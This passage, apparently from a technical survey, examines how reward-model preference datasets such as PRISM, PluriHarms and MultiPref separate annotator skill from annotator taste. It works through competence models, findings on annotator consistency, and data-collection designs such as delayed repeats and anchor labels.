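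A second trait that affects sharpness but not tastes, such as having more time, can't tell us how sharp experts are compared with novices. Suppose extra time raises the experts' weights from 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.75, and the novices' from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75. If time leaves tastes alone, we learn that it makes both groups 1.5 times as sharp. But we can still halve the novices' sharpness with and without the extra time, and double their tastes, without changing any probability. To compare the groups, we would also have to assume that they are equally sharp when they have the same amount of time, or that they become equally sharp when they have enough.

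Researchers treat similar traits in opposite ways. Liu, Lu and Sun's analysis of PRISM lets age and English fluency affect discrimination but not taste. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use age and education to define groups that may have different correct answers. Either choice may be reasonable for a particular task, but neither team derived its choice from the labels.

Education is a poor candidate for a trait that affects only sharpness. It may help people follow a complicated answer, but it also correlates with income, occupation and politics, and may teach people to like carefully qualified claims and technical vocabulary. These differences in background and taste could all change which response an annotator prefers.

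There is better reason to think that domain training improves judgment, but the improvement may not appear as discrimination at all. Suppose novices care about accuracy exactly as much as experts do but notice only half of the errors. Their observed weight on accuracy would be roughly 0.5, and their weight on brevity would stay at 0.5 because anyone can see how long a response is. These match the novices' weights in the example. The discrimination term multiplies every feature equally, so it cannot represent skill at noticing one kind of flaw. The model would instead need c = 1 and a taste shift of −0.5 on accuracy. Brevity would be a valid anchor and the analyst would get the right c, but would still mistake ignorance for a difference in values.

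An annotator's native language can be related to both error and values. Someone reading in a second language may miss sarcasm or an awkward phrase but check a sum as well as anyone. Language also varies with country, and people from different countries may disagree about how direct or deferential an assistant should be. Comparing native and second-language readers only on arithmetic prompts would be less likely to mistake value disagreement for error than including prompts about family quarrels, but it would measure the effect of language only on easier reading.

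Time spent is the most promising of these traits, since a few extra minutes seem unlikely to change anyone's values. But annotators choose how long to take. They may spend longer on close pairs, where even careful people often disagree, and Wallin and Huang point out that a quick answer can reflect fluency, guessing or a lack of engagement. Hurrying may also affect some judgments more than others, because checking a fact takes longer than seeing that a response is long. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session shift labels systematically. If tired annotators came to prefer short responses, time on the task would change their apparent preferences as well as their accuracy.

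Even a trait that does not affect annotators' values is useful only if it predicts how reliably they discriminate between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict annotators' inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms from their demographic, psychological and behavioral traits. The traits explained hardly any of the variation, and most coefficients could not be distinguished from zero. Inconsistency depended more on the combination of annotator and topic. Inconsistency is an imperfect measure of discrimination, but the result gives little reason to expect a standard demographic survey to identify careless annotators.

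### Missing preferences that look like noise

Analysts rarely know all the features that annotators care about, so it matters how omitting one from the model affects the estimates. Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025) used simulations to study a related question in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*. Their models have one equation for the average of a measurement, called the location, and another for its spread, called the scale. In annotation, taste corresponds to location and discrimination to the inverse of scale.

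In a simulation of 200 patients with an average of 15 visits each, age affected both the average measurement and its spread. Leaving age out of the equation for the average biased the estimated effects on the spread, even though the equation for the spread was correct. Leaving age out of the equation for the spread made the estimated effect on the average less precise but did not bias it. Adding irrelevant variables to both equations did no harm.

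If the model's coefficient on X differs from the true one by δ, the missing part δX ends up in the residual and raises its variance from ω to ω + δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The scale equation is then fitted to this larger variance. Jeanselme and colleagues found little distortion of the scale when they included age but modeled its effect as a straight line instead of the true sine wave. Leaving out an important preference may therefore distort the scale more than modeling it crudely.

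The same thing can happen with annotators. Suppose novices are as sharp as experts and have the same tastes for accuracy and brevity, but also like a warm tone, which experts ignore and the model does not include. If differences in warmth are independent of the other features and add a normal term with variance 3 to the novices' comparisons, then by the earlier flattening formula, the novices' estimated weights on accuracy and brevity shrink by a factor of √(1 + 3) = 2. These weights stay in proportion to the experts' weights, so expertise passes the test for a pure sharpness trait, and the analyst concludes that novices are half as sharp.

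These simulations concern continuous, normally distributed measurements, and the more reassuring half of the result does not carry over to choices. Repeated blood tests show the spread around a patient's average, but a choice between two responses does not show any spread, so a mistake about either discrimination or taste changes the estimate of the other. If novices care about accuracy as much as experts but have half their discrimination, an analyst who assumes equal discrimination will wrongly estimate that novices care less.

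It is still sensible to let every trait affect taste before letting it affect discrimination, because an analyst who does the reverse will mistake any taste difference that resembles noise for poor judgment.

### One true answer for each group

NUTMEG, the model that Ivey and colleagues propose, tries to estimate competence and group differences together. It extends an older method called MACE, which assumes that every item has one correct label and estimates how often each annotator gives it. NUTMEG allows a different correct label for each group of annotators. Its account of how a label arises has three steps:

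1. Each item has a true label for each group, and every label is equally likely beforehand.
2. Each time an annotator labels an item, they either answer seriously or "spam". The probability of a serious answer is the annotator's competence.
3. A serious annotator always gives the group's true label. A spamming annotator draws a label from a personal distribution that ignores the item.

An algorithm then searches for the true labels and competences that best explain the data. The model can separate labels from competences because it treats all disagreement within a group as error. If experts agree on one label and novices on another, NUTMEG estimates a different true label for each group, whereas MACE would tend to estimate low competence for the smaller group.

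Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels and five annotations each. They varied how often the groups' true labels differed and how often annotators spammed. As real disagreement became more common, MACE and four other methods, including majority vote, recovered fewer of the minority's true labels. NUTMEG still recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

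NUTMEG did less well at the extremes. It overestimated disagreement when the groups almost never disagreed and underestimated it when they almost always did. Small groups were also a problem. With 10% of labels spam and the groups disagreeing on a fifth of the items, five annotations per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of annotators. A minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 annotations per item. MultiPref has only two labels per pair from each group, so when two annotators in the same group disagree, NUTMEG would have to decide between them using their records on other pairs.

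The simulations follow the model's assumptions, including that everyone in a group shares one true label. If 30% of novices held firm minority views, NUTMEG would count many of their labels as spam, just as MACE does with a minority in the whole population.

Categorical labels also don't record the strength of a preference. In the running example, when two responses are equally long and one has one fewer error, 84% of experts and 69% of novices choose the one with fewer errors. If we treated "first response" and "second response" as the two labels, NUTMEG would find the same true label for both groups. If all the pairs were like this and spammers chose each side half the time, competence would be twice the share who chose the response with fewer errors, minus 1, or 0.68 for experts and 0.38 for novices. These figures would be the same whether novices judged half as sharply as experts or cared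 half as much about accuracy.

NUTMEG's true labels are more reliable than its competence scores. If the more accurate response is 150 words longer, experts favor it by 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25, and novices favor the shorter one by the same amount. Changing c would rescale the novices' preference but never reverse it. If each group is uniform, NUTMEG can therefore identify which response each group prefers without solving the problem of scale, but its competence scores are not comparable between groups.

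Ivey and colleagues also tried NUTMEG on a real dataset, POPQUORN, in which people rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They ran it separately with groups defined by gender, age, race and education, then trained classifiers on the resulting labels. For politeness, these classifiers predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE labels or all the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness did not vary systematically by group. They read the texts and found many that individuals could reasonably judge either offensive or inoffensive, such as encouragement that contained vulgar language.

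The politeness result shows that the cleaned labels are useful for prediction. It is weaker evidence that the discarded labels were mistakes, because Ivey and colleagues scored the classifiers against other annotators' raw labels, which contain both errors and unusual opinions. They also ran the model once per trait, so one person's labels could count as competent among people of the same education and as spam among people of the same age.

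## What preference datasets show about their annotators

Any model with annotator covariates needs traits that predict how people choose. Most of the evidence on whether traits do this comes from ratings of single texts. Only part of it applies to choices between two responses, because anything that raises all of a person's ratings by the same amount cancels out in a comparison. The general effect of age cancelled out in this way.

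### Traits and the level of ratings

PluriHarms is well suited to studying traits because all 100 annotators rated the same 150 prompts. Li and colleagues condensed the 21 psychological measures into three factors, added the ten demographic traits, and used all 13 to predict the harm ratings. Ten of them were statistically significant, but they explained only 2.3% of the variance. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Adding combinations of traits, such as political affiliation with toxicity experience, raised the explained variance to 6.9%. In a separate model, features of the prompts explained 27%.

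Even the 2.3% may be mostly due to chance. The model had a separate intercept for each prompt but none for each annotator, so it treated 150 ratings by one person as independent. This makes its p-values too small. With 100 people, ten traits unrelated to harm would by chance explain about 10/99, or 10%, of the variance in people's average ratings. If that variance were a fifth of the total, these traits would explain about 2% of all variance in the ratings.

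Effects of this kind would also cancel out in a comparison, since they shift all of a person's ratings together. But Li and colleagues also tested whether a person's traits change the weight they give to particular features, an effect that would remain in a comparison. They found many significant interactions, all small. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed the weight given to harm to children by about 0.03, apparently in standard deviations.

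Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, found larger differences on some items. They asked 252 people in the United States and India to rate a chatbot's last reply as "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and between 60 and 104 people rated each of 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully plays along. Among the people who rated it, 70% of the 23 Black annotators called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, but Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration.

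In multilevel models of all the conversations, with a random intercept for each annotator and each conversation, race and gender had little clear effect separately but mattered in combination. East Asian women, for instance, were less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely.

Adding demographics and the phase of data collection to a model with only random intercepts raised the variance explained from 59% to 60%, so they mostly redescribed differences that the intercepts had already captured. The part of the main model that contains demographics and phase explains 28% of the variance, far more than in PluriHarms, but phase had the largest effect of all, and the phases differed in their conversations and in where the annotators lived. The log-likelihood also improved by about 16% when demographics were added, but probably only because 44 of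 the 252 annotators (17%) did not report their race, and a model that uses race would normally leave out their ratings.

Homan and colleagues made a more informative comparison by fitting four models to the conversations that experts had graded for severity, from benign to extreme. The table gives each model's expected log predictive density, where higher is better.

| Response to severity | Demographics separately | Race combined with other traits and severity |
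|---|---|---|
| Same for all annotators, or varying only by race | −26,553.5 | −26,547.6 |
| Also varying from person to person | −26,514.2 | −26,510.0 |

Letting race interact with severity and the other traits improved the fit by 4 to 6 units, which may well be chance. Letting each person respond to severity in their own way improved it by 38 or 39 units. People therefore differ in ways that would affect their choices, and race and the other traits explain little of that difference. It remains unclear whether people differ in how well they judge severity or in taste, since someone who responds weakly to severity may be reading carelessly or may be harder to offend.

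Homan and colleagues also removed 31 annotators before the analysis. They flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, repeated the same answer, or took an odd amount of time, then inspected their answers by hand. These checks are sensible, but a person with rare values would also disagree unusually often, so the remaining sample may understate how much annotators differ.

### Predicting individuals from demographics

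A trait can affect a group's average rating and still be of little use for predicting how an individual member will rate. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this on ratings of online comments in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people, reduced the five-point scale to "toxic" or "not toxic", and trained a neural network with a separate output layer for each person. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly reassigned people to groups of the same sizes.

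Models with layers for the real groups predicted labels no better than models with layers for shuffled groups. For women, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weighs toxic and nontoxic labels equally, with a maximum of 100) was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was significant for any trait.

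Demographics had little room to improve predictions in that experiment, because the network had already seen about 17 ratings from each person in training, and those may reveal the same information as the person's age or gender. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested predictions for people absent from the training data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, to predict each rating. The model received the text either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

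For annotators who also appeared in the training data, the traits helped a little. The identifying number helped much more, and adding the traits to it made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the traits gave a negligible improvement over the text alone. To find out why traits helped at all with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues split those annotators by how common their profile was. The gains came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model had apparently used profiles such as "Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify individuals.

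This result shows why annotator covariates should be evaluated on people outside the training data. Only that test can show whether a trait helps predict the preferences of others who share it. If the same people appear in both training and test data, a reward model given a dozen traits can identify most of them and learn their individual habits, and the coefficients will seem to describe groups. PRISM's survey is so long that nearly every participant has a unique set of answers.

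The negative result is limited to four traits, which don't include politics, religion or occupation. Some of the datasets have many ratings but few annotators (104 for safety and 261 for intimacy), which makes it hard to learn how the four traits combine. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which traits improved predictions of individual ratings and identification numbers made them worse. Demographic effects seem to be strongest where the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments. A single coefficient for all prompts would average such an effect over thousands of prompts on unrelated topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

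Attitudes may explain ratings better than demographics do. According to Xu and Jurgens, moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a language model to summarize the values behind some of a person's past ratings. The summaries kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings and were more informative than demographics. However, because they are derived from the ratings, they are closer to verbal descriptions of random annotator effects than to covariates. A rater's consistent bias toward confident prose would enter the summary as readily as a value would.

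In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues gave language models 100 of each annotator's ratings and asked them to predict the other 50. GPT-4.1's average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 when it received average ratings instead and 23.3 when it received a written profile of the person's values. Because the data are ratings, part of the gain could come from learning that someone gives high numbers in general.

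### Offsets and slopes in PRISM

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much of the variation in PRISM's ratings is of this general kind. Raj first trained a reward model on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants, which gives each response a score r. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj then predicted their rating as

cₐ + kₐr.

The offset cₐ is the rating that participant a gives to a response with a score of zero, and the slope kₐ is how many points their rating rises for each unit of score. Because many participants gave few ratings, the method shrinks each offset and slope toward the population average, as with the estimates of annotators' taste weights.

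| Offset and slope | Typical error on held-out ratings (points) |
|---|---|
| None fitted | 27.13 |
| One of each for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The error in the last row is 8.58% lower than in the second. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the reduction fell to 5.88%. Most of the reduction comes from personal offsets, which have a standard deviation of about 11 points across people. Personal offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and personal slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%.

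When a participant compares two responses, the offset cancels and the predicted difference is kₐ(r₁ − r₂). As long as the slope kₐ is positive, the method predicts that every participant prefers the response with the higher score. Raj proves this and confirms it on the data, where 68.34% of preferences were predicted correctly with or without personal calibration. The 8.58% is therefore not evidence that people want different responses. The method has no term for taste, and it assumes that all 1,394 people rank responses in the same order but use the rating scale differently.

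The slope affects the strength of a predicted preference. It resembles discrimination, but it also depends on how much of the scale a person uses. Personal calibration improved the log-likelihood of held-out preferences by 5.7% on average, although the median improvement was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But if both ratings in a comparison come from the same person, that person's offset cancels, so the gain must come from the slopes. Only one participant's slope was negative after shrinkage, so hardly anyone in PRISM seems to prefer the opposite of what the pooled model predicts, though shrinkage would hide some mild cases.

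Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the offsets or slopes. After correction for multiple tests, the only detectable effect was of gender on the offset, which explained 1.8% of the variance. With about 1,400 people, a two-category trait that explained even 1% would probably have reached significance, so large effects are unlikely. This casts further doubt on Liu, Lu and Sun's finding, from the same dataset, that age clearly affects discrimination. If people aged 55 to 64 really responded more sharply to quality, they should also tend to have steeper slopes, although slope and discrimination are not identical.

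None of this tests whether traits change which responses people prefer, because Raj did not let the traits interact with features of the responses. The one effect that survived, a difference in offset between genders, would not appear in a dataset of choices.

The method worked about as well on PluriHarms, where it reduced the error by 9.66%. On MultiPref, the only dataset of five-point choices that Raj tried, the gain was 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 17.96%. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that effects are normally distributed, which suits a 100-point scale better than a five-point one. The small gain does not show that MultiPref's annotators are alike.

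### How often people contradict themselves

If traits explain little, much of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie et al. (2025) measured the inconsistency rate of about 25% mentioned earlier by having people label the same items more than once in four language tasks. They also reviewed the literature and found that researchers rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves.

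A self-contradiction rate of 25% would be enough to produce a lot of apparent conflict between annotators. Suppose that one response in every pair is better, that all annotators agree which one, and that each label has an independent 11.6% chance of being wrong. An annotator who saw a pair twice would contradict themselves about 2 × 0.116 × 0.884 ≈ 21% of the time, slightly less than Abercrombie et al. found. Four annotators would fail to agree on about 1 − 0.884⁴ ≈ 39% of pairs, the same share that Zhang and colleagues found disputed in MultiPref. Error alone could therefore produce a disagreement rate of 39%, although this is not an estimate for MultiPref, because the two tasks differ and real errors cluster on close pairs.

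Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM and PluriHarms, neither of which was designed to include them. In PRISM, they looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and counted a difference of 15 points or more between the two ratings as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies in 683 pairs, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. They judged 25 of these 44 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference.

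An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. These may be pairs of opening answers from the same conversation. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to six such pairs each, so the maximum is about 48,000, close to the appendix's count. If so, the 55% measures how often people liked one answer better than another, which the researchers had asked them to express. The median annotator's reported inconsistency on 56% of similar pairs may have the same problem. The 20% is more credible, but exact repeats occur only when someone types the same prompt again and gets the same reply. That probably happens most with greetings, about which few people have strong feelings.

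No one in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency with seven pairs of similarly worded prompts. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 71% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, but raters judged the other one worse by more than 15 points 8% of the time.

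One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, which is partly a matter of opinion. One "equivalent" pair consists of a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and a request for "the detailed steps" for doing so from someone who says they are studying penetration testing. An annotator could reasonably find the second request more dangerous. The 17% is best read as a mixture of carelessness and sensitivity to wording, and some of that sensitivity is justified.

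Both datasets contain ratings, and inconsistent ratings do not necessarily mean inconsistent choices. A person whose mood raises all their ratings by 20 points one day would look unreliable in these tests but would still choose the same response from every pair.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues scored the inconsistency of every annotator in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and a ratio near or above 1 as inconsistent.

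This ratio is the measure of inconsistency that traits did little to explain. The mixed model for PluriHarms covered 2,216 combinations of annotator and theme. Of 14 traits, only being female came close to significance, with a coefficient of 0.044 and a standard error of 0.024. The remaining variance was 0.036 between themes, 0.008 between annotators and 0.026 within the combinations. About half depended on the theme alone, and only 11% on lasting differences between annotators.

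The annotators with lower ratios also gave higher harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. They report that filtering annotators by consistency flipped the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, however, excluding the more inconsistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only that half flipped 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

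The ratio itself has a more serious flaw. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, so an attentive annotator ought to rate prompts within a theme differently. Suppose two people rank all the prompts in exactly the same order of harm and give each one either 0 or 100. The strict one gives 100 to 90% of the prompts in some theme and to 70% of all prompts. The tolerant one gives 100 to 40% of the theme and 20% of all prompts. Their ratios are

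strict: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

tolerant: (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5.

By this measure the tolerant person is highly inconsistent, but neither person has contradicted themselves. They differ only in how much they tolerate. A similar difference could account for much of the 13-point gap. It would also explain why the ratio depends so heavily on the theme, because the prompts in some themes span a wider range of harm than those in others.

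If so, a developer who dropped the "inconsistent" annotators would mistake a tolerant view of harm for noise and remove it. The flips are hard to interpret without a baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues drew five annotators at a time, and most PluriHarms prompts are borderline, so even two random halves of the annotators would disagree on some verdicts.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

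Of the three datasets, MultiPref comes closest to comparing levels of expertise directly. Its labels are choices between two responses, and two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs, but that figure doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Separate agreement rates between the two experts, between the two crowdworkers, and between experts and crowdworkers would help to show whether experts make fewer errors or have different preferences.

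For a given pair of responses, let p be the share of a group that would choose the first one, and call a = 2p − 1 the group's lean. It is 1 if everyone would choose the first response, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone would choose the second. Two randomly chosen members of the group agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + a²)/2.

By the same reasoning, an expert and a crowdworker agree with probability (1 + aₑa_c)/2, where aₑ and a_c are the leans of the two groups. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the averages of aₑ², a_c² and aₑa_c over all pairs, from which we can calculate

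R = average(aₑa_c) / √( average(aₑ²) × average(a_c²) ).

R is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the crowdworkers' lean is the same positive multiple of the experts' lean on every pair. Three hypothetical cases show what to expect. In each, the experts' discrimination is 1, and the differences in latent value between responses have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Crowdworkers compared with experts | Two experts agree | Two crowdworkers agree | Expert and crowdworker agree | R |
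|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, half the discrimination | 67% | 56% | 60% | 0.99 |
| Latent differences correlated at 0.5, same discrimination | 67% | 67% | 58% | 0.48 |
| Latent differences correlated at 0.5, half the discrimination | 67% | 56% | 55% | 0.49 |

If crowdworkers are only noisier, the mixed agreement rate falls between the two within-group rates. If the groups also want different things, it can fall below both. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, which would give R a standard error of roughly 0.05, ignoring ties and the fact that the same people label many pairs. This is large enough a sample to tell the first case from the other two.

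Even if R were near 1, it would be unclear whether crowdworkers agree with each other less often because they read carelessly or because they are a more varied group whose firm tastes partly cancel out. Repeated labels from the same person could distinguish these explanations, but MultiPref's 41,844 annotations are exactly four per pair, with none left for repeats.

A low R would be ambiguous too, because a gap in knowledge can look like a difference in taste. If experts notice factual errors that crowdworkers miss, the two groups will tend to prefer different responses whenever the response with the error is otherwise more attractive. Xu and Jurgens cite two studies in which such gaps arose in different ways. In one, untrained annotators did no better than chance at telling text by the language model GPT-3 from human writing, a question that has a right answer they lacked the skill to find.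 In the other, community members and academic annotators labeled gang-related language differently. The community members were probably the better judges of what the words meant, even though the academics had the formal training.

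## Collecting labels that make the separation possible

MultiPref contains no repeated comparisons, and no two people in PRISM rated the same item. A developer planning a new dataset can avoid both problems. The table lists eight features worth including, the unknown each helps to identify, and the assumption each requires.

| Feature | Unknown it helps to identify | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
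| Stable annotator identifiers | Anything personal: taste, discrimination, position bias | One person stands behind each identifier, with tastes that last through the project |
| Many labels per annotator | One person's weights, instead of the population's | The same weights apply to every pair, early and late in a session |
| Several annotators per pair | Differences between people, apart from the worth of the responses | Who sees a pair does not depend on their tastes |
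| Delayed repeats | Momentary error, apart from lasting preferences | People have forgotten their first answer but not changed their minds |
| Random order | Position bias | Position adds the same push whatever the content |
| Tie options | Near-indifference, and each person's cut-point | People call a tie because the responses seem equal, not to save effort |
| Anchor pairs | Discrimination relative to other annotators | Everyone values the difference within the pair equally |
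| Randomly assigned training or incentives | Disagreement that knowledge or effort would remove | The treatment leaves values alone |

Annotator identifiers cost almost nothing to record, and most of the other features are much less useful without them. For example, an analyst can't match a repeat label to the original without knowing who gave each one.

A single "tie" button would combine annotators who judged two responses equal with those who had no opinion. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" would distinguish the two groups, and an annotator who doesn't know which dose of a medicine is safe could choose "can't judge". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" to a question changed the answers dramatically, presumably because people without an opinion no longer had to invent one.

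### What repeated labels measure

The general equation has one pair-specific error, but a repeat splits it in two. Part of the error belongs to the moment and changes on a second reading. The rest is peculiar to this person and this pair but lasts. If L is everything that lasts and η is the momentary part, the two latent comparisons are

z₁ = L + η₁ and z₂ = L + η₂.

Suppose that η has variance 1 and that L varies across pairs with mean zero and variance V, both normally distributed. The annotator then makes the same choice twice with probability

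1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin( V / (1 + V) ).

This is 67% when V is 1 and 80% when V is 4.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their pairwise choices. Participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Ignoring ties, that implies a V of about 1.2, so momentary error contributed nearly as much to these choices as all lasting influences combined.

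Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers therefore left slight preferences out of the data for their reward model. The pattern is plausible, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent. Some mismatches may also be ties on the second occasion, since participants could answer "about the same".

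V measures how much of a choice persists across repeats, so it fully includes persistent errors. An annotator who wrongly believes on Monday that a dose is safe will still believe it on Thursday, and an unusual reading of "helpful" or a consistent bias toward confident prose will persist too. Repeats therefore help an analyst remove slips and guesses, but they cannot distinguish a value from a persistent error.

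Annotators can also seem consistent because they choose by position. An annotator who ignores the content and clicks the first response 80% of the time will choose the same response twice in 68% of repeats if the order stays the same, which matches the figure above. If the order is reversed, the rate falls to 32%. Reversing the order in a random half of the repeats therefore helps identify these annotators.

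Memory inflates agreement too. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (*Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, 2020) asked people to reproduce an earlier survey answer after about 20 minutes. Sixty percent could, and the researchers attributed 17% of those successes to memory, or about 10% of all respondents. If annotators copied a remembered choice in 10% of repeats, a true self-agreement of 70% would appear as 73%. Memory did not fade over the intervals they tested, so a slightly longer gap within one session may not help. For *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' messages, annotators labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. A gap of several days is probably safer for memorable pairs.

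Over a long gap, opinions may really change, as *Test–retest stability of patient experience items* notes about medical questionnaires. Annotators can also change their criteria. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. They may have converged on a shared idea of subjectivity, in which case their inconsistency came from learning. However, the subset included texts on which their first scores had differed by more than 50 points, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink by chance on a second attempt. Randomly choosing which texts to rescore avoids this distortion.

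### Training and incentives assigned at random

An annotator who consistently misreads responses may stop when someone corrects the mistake. Suppose a developer gives a randomly chosen half of the novice annotators a short briefing on medical facts. Random assignment means the two halves have the same tastes on average, so any later difference between them comes from the briefing.

In the earlier example, novices' observed weights on accuracy and brevity were both 0.5, while experts' were 1.0 and 0.5. If briefed novices have weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the gap in accuracy came from ignorance. If both weights rise in proportion, to 0.75, the briefing probably made them more careful. If the weights don't change, the gap may reflect a difference in values, or the briefing may have been poor.

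The briefing has to inform annotators without telling them what to prefer. It can say that twice this dose damages the liver, but if it tells them to prefer cautious answers, most will do so whatever they believe. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would similarly encourage annotators to hide minority tastes, though a bonus for accuracy works on pairs with a known answer.

### Anchors for the mean and variance of a reward

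Fang and colleagues use "anchor" in a slightly different sense, for a fixed threshold of quality. Their reward model gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ).

If two responses have mean utilities of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the first is chosen 76% of the time. Means of 6 and 5 with the same standard deviations also give 76%, as do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. Choices therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, and both can differ from prompt to prompt.

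The anchor labels record whether a single response passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be Φ⁻¹ of the probabilities that it passes each one. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

No other values fit the two probabilities. The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so they also put responses to different prompts on one scale.

Fang and colleagues train on both kinds of label together and prove that the estimates of r and s converge to the true functions, but the rate they prove is slow. Their bound on the error shrinks like n^(−h/(2h+d)), where n is the smaller of the number of comparisons and the number of anchored responses, d is the number of features, and h describes how smooth the functions are. With ten features and h = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many labels. A language model has thousands of features, so at the same smoothness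 the bound would shrink far more slowly.

In simulations where the anchor labels came from the same distribution as the preferences, the anchored model recovered both r and s, while the model without anchors did not. For real data, they had to construct the labels by scoring every response, either with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with a DeepSeek language model that graded it on six criteria, such as factual correctness and completeness. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. The table shows how accurate 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref were on two benchmarks. PPE-P consists of human preference votes.

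| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance, Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Mean and variance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Skywork alone | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.7% | 57.6% |

Anchors clearly help on RewardBench and hardly at all on PPE-P. Part of the gain may come from the information about good responses in the Skywork and DeepSeek labels rather than from identification. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have helped to separate these effects, but the experiments don't include one. But copying the anchor models' judgments can't explain the whole gain, because the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself on both benchmarks.

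It is harder to accept s as a measure of human disagreement. The identification result assumes that anchor labels and human choices come from the same latent values. In the real-data experiments, each response has one fixed machine-generated score, so the probability of passing a threshold reflects how well the reward model can predict that score from the text. Even a response that sharply divides people could have a perfectly predictable score.

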